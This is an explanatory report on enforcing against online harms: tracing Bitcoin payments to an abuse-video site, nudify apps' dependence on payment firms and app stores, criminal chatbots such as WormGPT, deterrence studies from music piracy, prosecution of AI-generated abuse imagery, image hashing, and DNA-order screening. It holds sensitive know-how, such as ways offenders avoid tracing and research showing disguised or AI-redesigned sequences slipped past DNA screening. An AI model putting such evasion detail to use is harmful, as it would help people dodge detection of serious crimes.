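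Welcome to Video, a Tor site that operated from 2015 to 2018, shows how much this record can reveal. Jong Woo Son ran it from his home in South Korea. Members paid in Bitcoin for abuse videos or earned access by uploading their own, and the site gave each member a separate Bitcoin address. According to the US Department of Justice, the site received at least 420 bitcoins in at least 7,300 payments. These were worth more than $370,000 at the time, an average of about $50 per payment.

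American investigators traced Bitcoin payments to exchange accounts, which led them to customers and to Son. He had also left his server's real internet address in the code of the site's pages. Police seized the server in March 2018. By October 2019, authorities had arrested 337 suspected users worldwide and rescued at least 23 children. The payment records helped police find people who were abusing children, whereas a complaint to a bank would have closed one account.

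Tracing works less well against careful users. Members who paid with uploads left no payment to follow. Some cryptocurrencies, such as Monero, hide addresses and amounts, and mixing services such as Tornado Cash obscure where coins came from. The paid trade on Tor has also continued. *Payment methods and investigation of financial transactions in online sexual exploitation* reports that 197 of the 288 dark web sites that the IWF found selling such material in 2019 took only virtual currency. The IWF's *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis* reports that 607 of the 705 dark web pages the IWF identified in 2025 were commercial.

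### Nudify apps

Nudify apps sell fake nudes. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users via Apple, Google, Meta* reports that the sites charge monthly subscriptions or sell coins that customers exchange for images. Like the spam shops, these businesses need payment companies, hosts and a steady supply of new customers.

Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, reported 24 million visitors to nudify sites in September 2023. By 2026, the sites studied in ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The two counts may cover different sites, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. In July 2025, WIRED reported an estimate that 85 sites together might be earning up to $36 million a year.

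Those 85 sites relied heavily on well-known companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary. Hosting is probably the easiest of these services to replace, as it was for the spam shops.

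Advertising has been hard to stop even on a single company's platforms. Meta promised a crackdown in June 2025 and sued the company behind one network of nudify apps. But Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 25,000 ads for such tools on Meta's platforms that year, at least 9,156 of them after September 10. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) found that another 4,431 had appeared since December 4. Some of the ads led to services that didn't deliver the promised images, so the ad counts overstate the number of working tools.

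Removing the advertisements would directly affect only a small share of visits. ISD gives the origin of traffic to the ten most popular sites:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.4% |
| Unpaid search results | 25% |
| Links on other sites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Social media and display advertisements together account for about 6% of visits to these sites. Their full influence is probably greater, since someone who types in an address may have first seen it in an advertisement. Search engines could affect four times as many visits by removing the sites from their results.

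App stores have more control because they can block people from both installing an app and paying through it. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Each company removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted them. The group then tested whether store searches led users to such apps, and its *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple removed another 15 and Google another seven. Customers can still use nudify websites in a browser.

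Lawsuits have closed some sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the most visited sites were offline or unavailable in California. ClothOff, one of the best-known services, also faces a lawsuit, but its main address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

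Legislators have started to target nudify tools. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers published images, not the apps, but in December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban creating or supplying the tools, and in March 2026 the European Parliament voted for a ban on them. On April 1, 2026, ISD could still reach 163 nudify sites from Britain, and only two checked that users were adults, though it was too early to judge the new bans.

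Overall use has not visibly fallen. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Traffic might have grown faster without the removals and lawsuits, and a visit doesn't always produce an image. But the pressure has been much less systematic than Microsoft's campaign against counterfeit software. Apple and Google removed many of the apps only after outsiders found them, and operators could continue on the web.

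The victims are also in a weaker position than Microsoft was. A software company can recognize its own product in any shop, make a test purchase and complain as the trademark owner, but a woman in a fake nude often doesn't know which site made it. A regulator or a specialized organization could make the test purchases instead and pursue every new account. Many nudify customers are probably casual users, so some would give up if they could no longer pay by card, as many vDOS customers apparently did. Others would look for a free service.

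### Paid criminal chatbots and free models

The market for criminal chatbots already includes free alternatives. In 2023, WormGPT was sold by subscription as a chatbot that would write fraudulent emails and malicious code. Its seller said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model, and shut the service down within months, after press attention. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found two newer services under the same name, one using xAI's Grok and the other using Mistral's Mixtral. xAI could ban the account behind the Grok service, but the Mixtral service could run without a Mistral account because the model's weights are public.

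In November 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks described another successor, WormGPT 4, which cost $50 a month, and a similar tool, KawaiiGPT, which was free. Blocking payment could put WormGPT 4 out of business but would not affect KawaiiGPT.

Payment pressure can also harm lawful trade. Card companies care about their reputation as well as the law, and processors needed no court order to press Civitai to restrict its models. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including legal ones, under similar pressure. A narrow rule against nudify tools would be easier to defend than a ban on everything a payment company considers bad for its reputation.

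Cutting off payment and advertising does not affect someone who makes images at home with a free model. Their only purchases are a computer and electricity, which look the same as a gamer's. Stricter payment controls may even lead some customers of nudify services to learn to run a model themselves, and police would then have no upload or payment records to seize.

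## Finding and prosecuting individual users

When someone makes images at home with a free model, there is no site to close or account to cut off, so the remaining target is the person. Police, or a company whose rights were infringed, must first identify the user. File-sharing networks made this fairly easy, because anyone offering a file had to show strangers the network address to download it from.

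### What a network address gives away

An internet provider gives each customer's connection a numerical address. On a peer-to-peer network, a computer that offers a file has to reveal this address to anyone who wants a copy, which can include a record company or a police officer. The address contains no name, but the provider usually has records of which customer was using it at a given time.

Who may request a user's name from an internet provider depends on the law. American record companies at first used subpoenas that a court clerk issued without a judge's review. In December 2003, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow such subpoenas against a provider that only carried the traffic. The companies then sued unnamed "John Does" and asked judges to order the providers to identify them.

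Even then, the name only identifies the person who pays the bill. A relative, a guest or a neighbour may have used the connection, so police usually need further evidence from the computer itself. Britain's surveillance watchdog has also described cases in which police went to the homes of innocent people because an address or time had been mistyped.

### Lawsuits against American file-sharers

The RIAA announced in June 2003 that it would sue people who shared music, and it filed its first 261 suits on September 8. Tens of millions of Americans were downloading songs, so it could sue only a tiny fraction of them. *Lesson Spurned* (Bachmann 2007) explains that the suits were meant mainly to frighten everyone else, rather than to dissuade the individuals sued.

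The recording industry's suits against music file swappers seemed to work quickly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004) reports that the share of online Americans who downloaded music fell by half. The Media Leader's *Legal crackdown scares off music downloaders* puts the share at 29% of internet users (35 million people) between March and May 2003 and 14% (18 million) in November and December. A fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said they did so less often because of the suits.

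Music downloading had begun to fall before anyone was in court. According to The Register's *RIAA legal threat cuts P2P downloads by 23%*, the research company NPD estimated that 14.5 million American households downloaded music in April 2003 and 10.4 million in June. The number of songs downloaded fell from 852 million to 655 million. The threat of legal action may explain the drop, but many students also leave their universities' fast connections in early summer.

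The surveys may overstate the fall in downloading, because once the lawsuits began, people had a reason to lie to a stranger who asked whether they downloaded music.

Music downloading also recovered quickly. *Lawsuits deter some file-sharers* (BBC News, April 2004) reported that 14% of online Americans said they had stopped downloading, but that the number of people getting music online was rising again. Some had moved to legal services and others to less well-known file-sharing programs.

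In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues observed file sharing directly, so their results didn't depend on people reporting it honestly. They tracked more than 2,000 individuals as the music industry made threats and filed lawsuits. Sharing fell, and people who offered many files reacted differently from those who offered few, but plenty of music remained available. If a popular song were on 100,000 computers and nine in ten owners stopped sharing it, the other 10,000 could still supply anyone who wanted it.

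### New laws in Sweden and France

On April 1, 2009, Sweden began letting copyright owners obtain the identities of suspected file-sharers. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) says that an internet exchange, where providers' networks connect, reported a significant drop in Swedish traffic a day later. The law was a better test of deterrence than the American suits because it took effect on a single day and only in Sweden.

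*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. In the first six months, Swedish internet traffic was 16% lower than the comparison predicted and music sales were 36% higher. An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), put the fall in traffic at 18% and found no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales. Total traffic is a rough measure of file sharing because it includes everything else people do online, but the rise in music sales also suggests that file sharing fell.

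After six months the effects had almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. Some Swedish providers had stopped keeping the records that linked IP addresses to customers, and an early test case, brought by audiobook publishers, was still in the courts three years later. Swedes had apparently overestimated the risk in April and lowered their estimate by the autumn.

France tried warnings backed by the threat of a penalty. Under a 2009 law, a new public authority, Hadopi, sent an email after a first offence and a registered letter after a second. A third could lead to a fine and, until 2013, loss of the internet connection.

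Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in five other European countries. After the French became widely aware of the law in spring 2009, song sales were 22.5% higher and album sales 25% higher than the comparison predicted. The gain was larger for heavily pirated genres such as rap. It began more than a year before the authority sent its first warning, so if the law caused the early gain, it did so through publicity. Anything else that made iTunes more popular in France that spring could have had a similar effect.

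Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*. They surveyed 2,000 French internet users and found that the law had not deterred people from piracy or reduced how much pirates took. Hadopi monitored only peer-to-peer networks, and people who knew many other pirates were more likely to use channels it didn't monitor, such as streaming sites.

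Both studies could be partly right. The survey compared people who thought detection likely with people who thought it unlikely, after the whole country had heard of the law, so it could have missed a fear that everyone shared. The sales study could detect that fear, but it covered only one shop's sales, and the extra customers may have been people who had never pirated much. Either way, the law gave determined users a reason to move to a channel where nobody was recording addresses. After a single download, a local AI model can also be used without anyone recording the user's address.

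### How police choose among visible suspects

Police also use network addresses to find people who share abuse imagery. Investigators' software uses hash matching to find computers that offer known images. In *Measuring a year of child pornography trafficking by US computers*, Wolak, Liberatore and Levine (2014) analysed data that one such program, RoundUp, collected on Gnutella between October 2010 and September 2011. They counted 244,920 American computers sharing 120,418 different known files. Both counts are lower limits because RoundUp missed some of the sharing and could recognize only known images.

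Police could not have pursued them all. Another study by Wolak and colleagues estimated that American police made 4,901 arrests for crimes involving possession of abuse imagery in 2009, equal to 2% of the computers seen on this one network in a year. The comparison is rough because the years differ, one person may own several computers, and many of the arrests had nothing to do with Gnutella. But unless police made dozens of times more arrests in 2011, most people who openly shared this material that year were not arrested for it.

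More than 80% of the computers shared fewer than ten known files or appeared on fewer than ten days, while 915 computers, fewer than 1%, each shared 100 or more known files. Wolak and colleagues calculated that arresting the people behind those 915 and removing their files could cut the number of different known files on the network by as much as 30%, because many abuse files were on very few computers. Suing heavy sharers of music had no comparable effect because many other people had the same songs. The 30% is a maximum, since someone with a private copy of a removed file could start sharing it the next day.

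Hurley, Prusty and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Child Pornography Trafficking on P2P Networks*, looked for the best order in which to pursue suspects on the Gnutella and eMule networks. Their measure gave priority to people whose removal would make the most files unavailable. It worked better than choosing by number of days online or by size of collection, which is wasteful if the largest collections all contain the same files. They also found that more than 90% of regular users of the anonymity software Tor on these networks revealed a non-Tor IP address at least once after they started using it.

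Police also want to find people who are abusing children, which may matter more than reducing the number of files on a network. These people are not necessarily the largest sharers. *Characterization of contact offenders and child exploitation material trafficking* (Bissias, Levine and colleagues, 2016) covers five networks from mid-2011 through 2014 and includes a survey of police about the people they had arrested. Investigators had identified 9.5% of those people as having abused a child in person. On BitTorrent, the figure was 29% among people who shared the most severe material and 15% among those who shared the least severe. Severity therefore helps police find abusers, but police who relied on it alone would miss many of them. British police also use a risk assessment tool that considers previous offences and access to children.

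Bissias and colleagues estimated that about 840,000 installations of file-sharing programs worldwide were sharing abuse imagery in a given month, or about three for every 10,000 internet users. The number fell during the study. Arrests may have contributed, but people were also moving to other services, and the two effects cannot be separated using the study's data.

### Heavy sentences for darknet traders

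Tor hides the IP addresses of people who trade on darknet markets, so police depend on undercover purchases, intercepted parcels, payment records and seized servers. In Operation RapTor, announced in May 2025, police in ten countries arrested 270 sellers and buyers using intelligence from four markets they had taken down. Few traders are arrested in any one year, and governments have tried to make up for this with severe punishment and publicity.

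Ross Ulbricht, who founded Silk Road, received the most severe sentence. An American court gave him life in prison without parole in May 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. For *We know where you are, what you are doing*, Ladegaard collected daily sales data from two large markets over ten months that included the trial and the sentence. Trade increased after periods of heavy media coverage of police work, and again after Ulbricht's conviction and sentence. Sales should have fallen after each event if punishment deterred other traders.

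Ladegaard's explanation, according to Boston College, is that more people learned from the coverage that such markets existed. The sentence may still have scared off some traders while more newcomers arrived, since total sales would show only the difference. Trade was also growing for other reasons. RAND Europe found that darknet drug transactions tripled in the three years after the FBI closed Silk Road, while revenue roughly doubled, the Daily Dot reports. News of the sentence reached every market at once, so Ladegaard had no unaffected market for comparison. The results are good evidence against a large deterrent effect, but weaker evidence that publicity caused the growth.

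Operation Bayonet seems to have frightened some sellers more than Ulbricht's life sentence did. Ordinary sellers could learn little about their own risk from the punishment of a market's founder. But after the news that police had run Hansa for weeks and read its messages, every Hansa seller had reason to think police might already have their name.

### Where a private AI user becomes visible

Someone who generates images at home does not need to share an address with any other computer, so software like RoundUp cannot detect them. Hash matching would not recognize new images anyway. Police learn about such a user only when something leaves the computer or somebody looks at what is stored on it.

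Selling is the riskiest thing a user can do, because a seller has to attract strangers. Hugh Nelson, an Englishman, used software with AI functions to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, and sold some of the images to the people who had supplied the photographs. Police caught him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer in a chatroom. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for offences that included encouraging others to rape children.

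Buyers leave traces as well. In November 2024, Danish police arrested a man who ran a website for abuse images he had generated with AI. Users around the world received a password after making a token payment. Police found the users through the site, and authorities in 19 countries acted against them in Operation Cumberland, mostly on a single day in February 2025. Denmark led the operation with Europol's support. When Europol announced it, authorities had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25, searched 33 homes and seized 173 electronic devices. Europol described the case as exceptionally difficult because many countries had no law that clearly covered such images.

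Operation Cumberland resembled the seizure of Kidflix. Police found one man who published his AI-generated abuse images, and then the people who visited his site. The operation is sometimes taken as proof that police can catch people who use AI to make abuse imagery, but someone who made the same images at home and showed them to nobody would not have been among the 273 people identified.

Many users show the images they make to somebody. Steven Anderegg, an American software engineer, allegedly made hundreds of abuse images on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator. Making them alerted no one. According to the government, he then sent some to a minor on Instagram and explained how he had made them. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the messages to NCMEC. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home.

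Victims can also identify an offender, often without technical evidence. When a fake nude of a pupil circulates at a school, only a limited number of people know the victim and had a reason to make it. But the victim can only help identify the offender after finding out that the image exists. In fraud and hacking, the offender must contact the victim, enter a computer system or collect money, and police can investigate those steps.

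Police may also find a model or its output on a device they seized for another reason, and relatives or repair technicians sometimes come across images. What police can do next depends on whether the law punishes making or keeping such material in private.

### Britain's offence for image generators

British law has long banned the possession of abuse images that show no real child, including realistic computer-made ones. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating such images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it can cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

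This would let police bring a charge when they seize a computer containing a model built to produce abuse imagery, even if they find no images on it. They could also charge someone who trains such models and gives them away, without having to prove what any recipient did.

The tool must have been "made or adapted" for this purpose, so an unmodified general image generator would seem to fall outside the offence, even though someone could misuse it. An adapter trained on abuse images would clearly fall within it. A model adapted for legal pornography that can also produce illegal images is harder to classify, and courts will probably have to consider the maker's intent.

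People who received the file without asking for it have a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. So do people who can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A website that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it did not know about the tool and removes it promptly after finding out. This gives model repositories a reason to act on reports, but not to check every upload.

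Parliament has passed the law, but section 72 takes effect only on a date that a minister has to set. In late August 2026, the section's entry on the government's legislation website, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still described it as "prospective". Separate new offences cover nudify tools. The Home Office published guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15.

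### Private possession in the United States

The US Constitution limits what the government can prosecute users for in their own homes. The government charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them. He argued that the First Amendment protected his possession of them at home. The government conceded that the charged images did not show any real child.

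Four Supreme Court decisions bear on this argument.

| Decision | Material | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films | A state can't punish someone merely for having them at home |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual films of real children | A state can ban their distribution, whether or not they are obscene |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Sexual photographs of real children | A state can ban possession, even at home |
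| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Images that look like children but were made without any | Congress can't ban them unless they are obscene |

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with a narrower law, which covers images of nonexistent children only if the images are obscene. The four decisions don't settle Anderegg's case. Obscene images made without a real child are generally unprotected, but the Court had not decided whether someone may keep them at home.

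In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, decided on August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge against Anderegg. The other three charges remain. The judges reasoned that *Osborne* allowed a ban on possession at home to protect the children in the photographs, and Anderegg's images had no such children. They therefore applied *Stanley*, under which protection depends on where the material is kept.

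The government argued that AI images should be treated differently because offenders could use them to groom children, they could make abuse seem normal, and a ban could shrink the market for images of real children. It also argued that police increasingly can't tell real images from generated ones, so offenders with real images may escape while officers search for victims who don't exist. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could overturn that decision. The 2002 decision had left room for stronger evidence that such images lead to abuse, but the government had supplied none, and the research the judges found themselves was inconclusive.

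The fourth argument has gained the most force since 2002, when making a convincing fake photograph took a skilled artist a long time. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask for new guidance from the Supreme Court, and they added an argument the government had not raised. Researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major training dataset for image generators. If demand for generated images creates demand for real ones to train on, a ban on possession would again protect real children, as in *Osborne*.

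The ruling is narrow. It doesn't protect images of real children, and it doesn't address ordinary photographs that someone has altered to make a real child appear in a sexual scene. It binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It also leaves the production charge in place, and anyone who generates an image at home has produced it. The appeals court did not have to decide whether the government may punish someone for producing an image that never leaves the house.

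Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, was less receptive to such arguments in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. Seaton, who was convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, argued that the law could not apply to him because no real child was involved. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that obscene images have no First Amendment protection. Receiving something from outside is different from having it at home, so the two rulings don't directly conflict. Seaton's lawyers filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in March 2026, asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

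The Anderegg ruling probably has little effect on detection, since police rarely learn of a user who keeps everything at home. It may affect searches more. To get a warrant, police need good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and in those three states a tip that someone merely keeps generated images at home may no longer be enough.

### Deterrence and the privacy cost of detection

In the simplest economic model of deterrence, an offender weighs the benefit of a crime against the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. The RIAA had sued about 35,000 people by the end of 2008, when it stopped filing mass lawsuits. If 18 million people were downloading songs, about 0.2% of them were sued over five years. Most of those sued settled for a few thousand dollars. At $3,500 per settlement, the expected penalty was about $7 per downloader, less than the price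 of an album.

A $7 risk would not have made half the downloaders stop, so those who did stop presumably thought the risk was far greater, or feared exceptional cases like that of Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. Deterrence depends on the risk people believe they face, and in Sweden that belief seems to have lasted about six months without visible enforcement.

In the model, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of getting caught. But Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much better evidence that certainty of capture deters people than that longer sentences do. Ladegaard's results fit this finding. Raising the maximum sentence from five years to ten would probably do little to deter someone who uses a local model and expects nobody ever to know.

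The chance of detection is harder to raise for private use because it has a ceiling. Suppose 1,000 people make illegal images at home, 300 of them eventually do something another person could notice, and police catch a tenth of those 300, or 30 people. With twice as many investigators, police might catch 60. But no number of investigators could catch more than 300 without searching the computers of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

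Almost everyone affected by such searches would be innocent. If private generation were as common as the sharing of abuse imagery that Bissias and colleagues measured, inspectors who searched a million people's computers would find about 300 offenders and expose the private files of about 999,700 other people, including medical records, legal correspondence and intimate photographs.

Britain has chosen a more limited power. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, customs officers will be able to require a traveller to unlock a device for inspection if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse imagery. Refusal would count as obstruction. The power applies only at the border and only to suspects, so it will affect few private users. How intrusive it becomes will depend on what officers accept as reasonable suspicion.

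More investigators would do more good, and intrude less on privacy, if police assigned them to suspects who are already visible. In the year Wolak and colleagues studied, hundreds of thousands of American computers openly shared known abuse images, and police could pursue only a small percentage of their owners. Some people who trade such images today probably also generate them with AI, and a search of their devices could reveal private use that no network monitoring would have found.

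## Stopping harm where it reaches other people

AI output that never leaves the user's computer rarely harms anyone else. To defraud a person, break into a company or humiliate a classmate, the user has to send something out, and other people can check it on the way.

Some harm can't be stopped at the point where it reaches other people. A sexual image made from a real child's photograph exploits that child even if nobody else sees it, and so does a model trained on pictures of the child's abuse. A local model can also help someone plan a stalking campaign or an assault without anything unusual leaving the computer before the crime. In these cases police still have to find the user.

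### Drugs in the post

Darknet markets hid who was trading, but sellers still had to deliver the goods. Many mailed them, so each parcel carried an address where somebody could collect it and passed through sorting offices where staff could X-ray it.

The volume of mail protected sellers. In January 2018 a US Senate subcommittee reported that almost 500 million international packages had entered the country the previous year. The Postal Service had advance electronic details for only 36% of them, and it produced about 80% of the packages that customs officers asked to inspect.

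Sellers could also treat seizures as a business cost, and many promised to resend a lost order. If customs officers seize a fraction *q* of parcels and the seller resends each order until it arrives, an order takes 1/(1 − *q*) parcels on average. A seller facing a 10% seizure rate would therefore send only about 11% more drugs.

A US law of October 2018 required electronic details for international parcels, and in May 2019 China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China then fell, though the two measures came too close together to separate their effects. But Mexican groups made more of the drug from Chinese ingredients and brought it over the land border, and American deaths from synthetic opioids roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. Interception is more useful to investigators, because a seized parcel gives them an address where they can deliver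 it under surveillance and arrest whoever accepts it.

### How platforms recognize a known image

Someone who posts an image sends it through a platform's servers, where software can check every upload. An ordinary hash changes completely if anyone resizes the file, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture does. PDQ, a method that Facebook published in 2019, works as follows:

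1. An analyst at an organization such as NCMEC or the IWF looks at an image and confirms that it is illegal.
2. A program shrinks the image to a grid of 64 by 64 grey dots, which removes colour and fine detail.
3. It describes the grid as a mixture of 256 broad patterns of light and dark.
4. For each pattern, it writes 1 if the pattern's strength is above the median and 0 if it is below. The result is a string of 256 digits, which the organization can share without sharing the picture.
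5. The platform computes the same kind of string for each upload and counts the positions in which it differs from each string on the list. It typically treats 31 or fewer differences as a match.
6. The platform blocks the upload. American companies must also report apparent abuse imagery to NCMEC, although federal law doesn't require them to look for it.

The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of their 256 positions, with a standard deviation of about 8 if the digits behave randomly. A limit of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below that average, so false matches should be very rare. The method also misses newly generated images, because they are unrelated to every picture on the list, even if they show the same kind of abuse. Hash matching can stop further copies of a new image after an analyst has found and confirmed it, but anyone with a generator can make another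 image in seconds.

Victims can add images to some hash lists themselves. StopNCII, a British service, is for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down is for people who were under 18 in the picture. Both services compute the hash on the victim's device and send only the hash to participating platforms. This works for fake images as well as real photographs. But the victim must have a copy of the image, and sites that specialize in such material have little reason to take part.

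### Finding images nobody has seen before

Platforms look for new abuse images with classifiers trained on confirmed examples. Few organizations may lawfully hold such examples, so these classifiers are hard to build and test. The classifiers already produce results on hosted services, as Anthropic's reports to NCMEC show.

The main difficulty is that illegal images are a tiny share of uploads. Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day, 100 of them illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 would flag 90 illegal images and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to look at more than 100 private pictures for each illegal one they found.

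Human review doesn't remove every error. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin because a nurse had asked for a picture before a medical appointment. Google's software flagged the photograph, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

A classifier can recognize nudity in sexual images of adults, but it can't determine whether the person shown consented to publication or, often, whether the image is real. That person usually knows both, so American law relies on them to request removal.

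### The 48-hour rule and encrypted messages

The US Take It Down Act, which is not formally connected to NCMEC's service of the same name, became law on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images, including convincing fakes, of an identifiable person without their consent. It gave platforms that mainly carry users' content a year to set up a removal process.

A victim, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the victim did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from companies that don't comply. The Act does not require platforms to search for images before anybody complains.

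Civil liberties groups object that the Act encourages platforms to delete images before checking whether a request is valid. It protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the request. Someone could exploit this to suppress journalism or legal pornography. For victims, 48 hours may still be far too long, because a whole school can see and save a fake within an afternoon, and removing it from one platform doesn't delete saved copies.

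End-to-end encryption limits all these methods, because a company that can't read messages can't compute their hashes. Meta began to encrypt Messenger chats by default in December 2023. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports that year and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new practice of combining related reports, but after adjusting for that, NCMEC still counted fewer incidents in 2024, at 29.2 million. It thinks encryption may explain part of the remaining difference.

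Companies that run encrypted services can still act on what they can see. WhatsApp checks profile photos and group names, and it receives copies of recent messages when a user reports a chat. These methods work when a recipient objects, but they do little about groups whose members all want the material. Moving generation to local models also gives such groups a steady supply of new images that aren't on any list of known material.

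### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who plans a biological weapon with a local model still needs physical materials, so a supplier may be the first outsider able to notice.

Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA. The customer uploads the sequence of chemical letters they want, and the company's software cuts it into short overlapping stretches and searches databases of known organisms for similar ones. If the closest match comes from a dangerous virus or a toxin gene, the software flags the order and a biologist examines it. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason for the order.

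Companies that screen DNA orders long checked stretches of 200 letters, and newer guidelines call for 50. Most false alarms arise because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. Chance matches are not the problem, because there are 4<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible sequences of 50 letters.

In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had shipped them. The companies broke no law by selling the fragments. The result shows that a determined customer could get past screening, but not that an amateur could have built the virus, because turning fragments into a live virus takes considerable skill.

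The other test was whether AI could disguise the sequence itself. Screening programs look for similarity to known genes, but a protein can sometimes keep its function after most of its sequence has changed. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used freely available protein-design models to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. They reported that some screening programs missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

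Most of this screening began voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, follow a common protocol and say they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A company outside the group can attract customers by delivering faster and asking fewer questions, which puts careful companies at a financial disadvantage.

Older American laws bind companies only in certain cases. For example, companies need a licence to export genetic material from listed pathogens, and strict rules govern possession of complete genomes of some viruses. The table lists the main attempts to require general screening.

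| Measure | Whom it addresses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US screening framework, April 2024 | Researchers with federal funding, who would have to buy from companies that screen | In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days; the deadline passed without one |
| British guidance, October 2024 | DNA companies and their customers | Voluntary |
| European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU | A proposal, which binds nobody until the Parliament and member states adopt it |
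| Bill by US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, early 2026 | All American DNA companies | When the senators introduced it, no federal law required screening of every order |

DNA production could become more decentralized. Laboratories can already buy benchtop synthesizers that make short pieces of DNA, which lets users print it in-house instead of ordering it from a DNA company. Manufacturers can check buyers and build screening into the machines, but a device is hard to control once someone else has it. Screening also doesn't stop people from getting poisons from plants or bacteria they collect in nature.

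### Finding and fixing software flaws first

Attackers who use AI to break into computers usually need a software flaw that the owner hasn't fixed. UK AISI describes the 4-to-7-month lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, tested how well this works. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. One flaw arose when a request reached its memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

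The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) contains the maintainers' account. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) is the fullest report of the leak, and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives exact times for the last day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory flaw, but work on a fix stalls |
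| July 30, 2026 | The security company Calif begins an audit |
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI independently report the cause of the flaw, and Calif shows that attackers could use it |
| October 17 | Amazon sees the first attempted attacks |
| October 20 | The flaws' identifiers circulate online, and Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| October 21, early | The software distributor Chainguard releases files that contain the fix |
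| October 21, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

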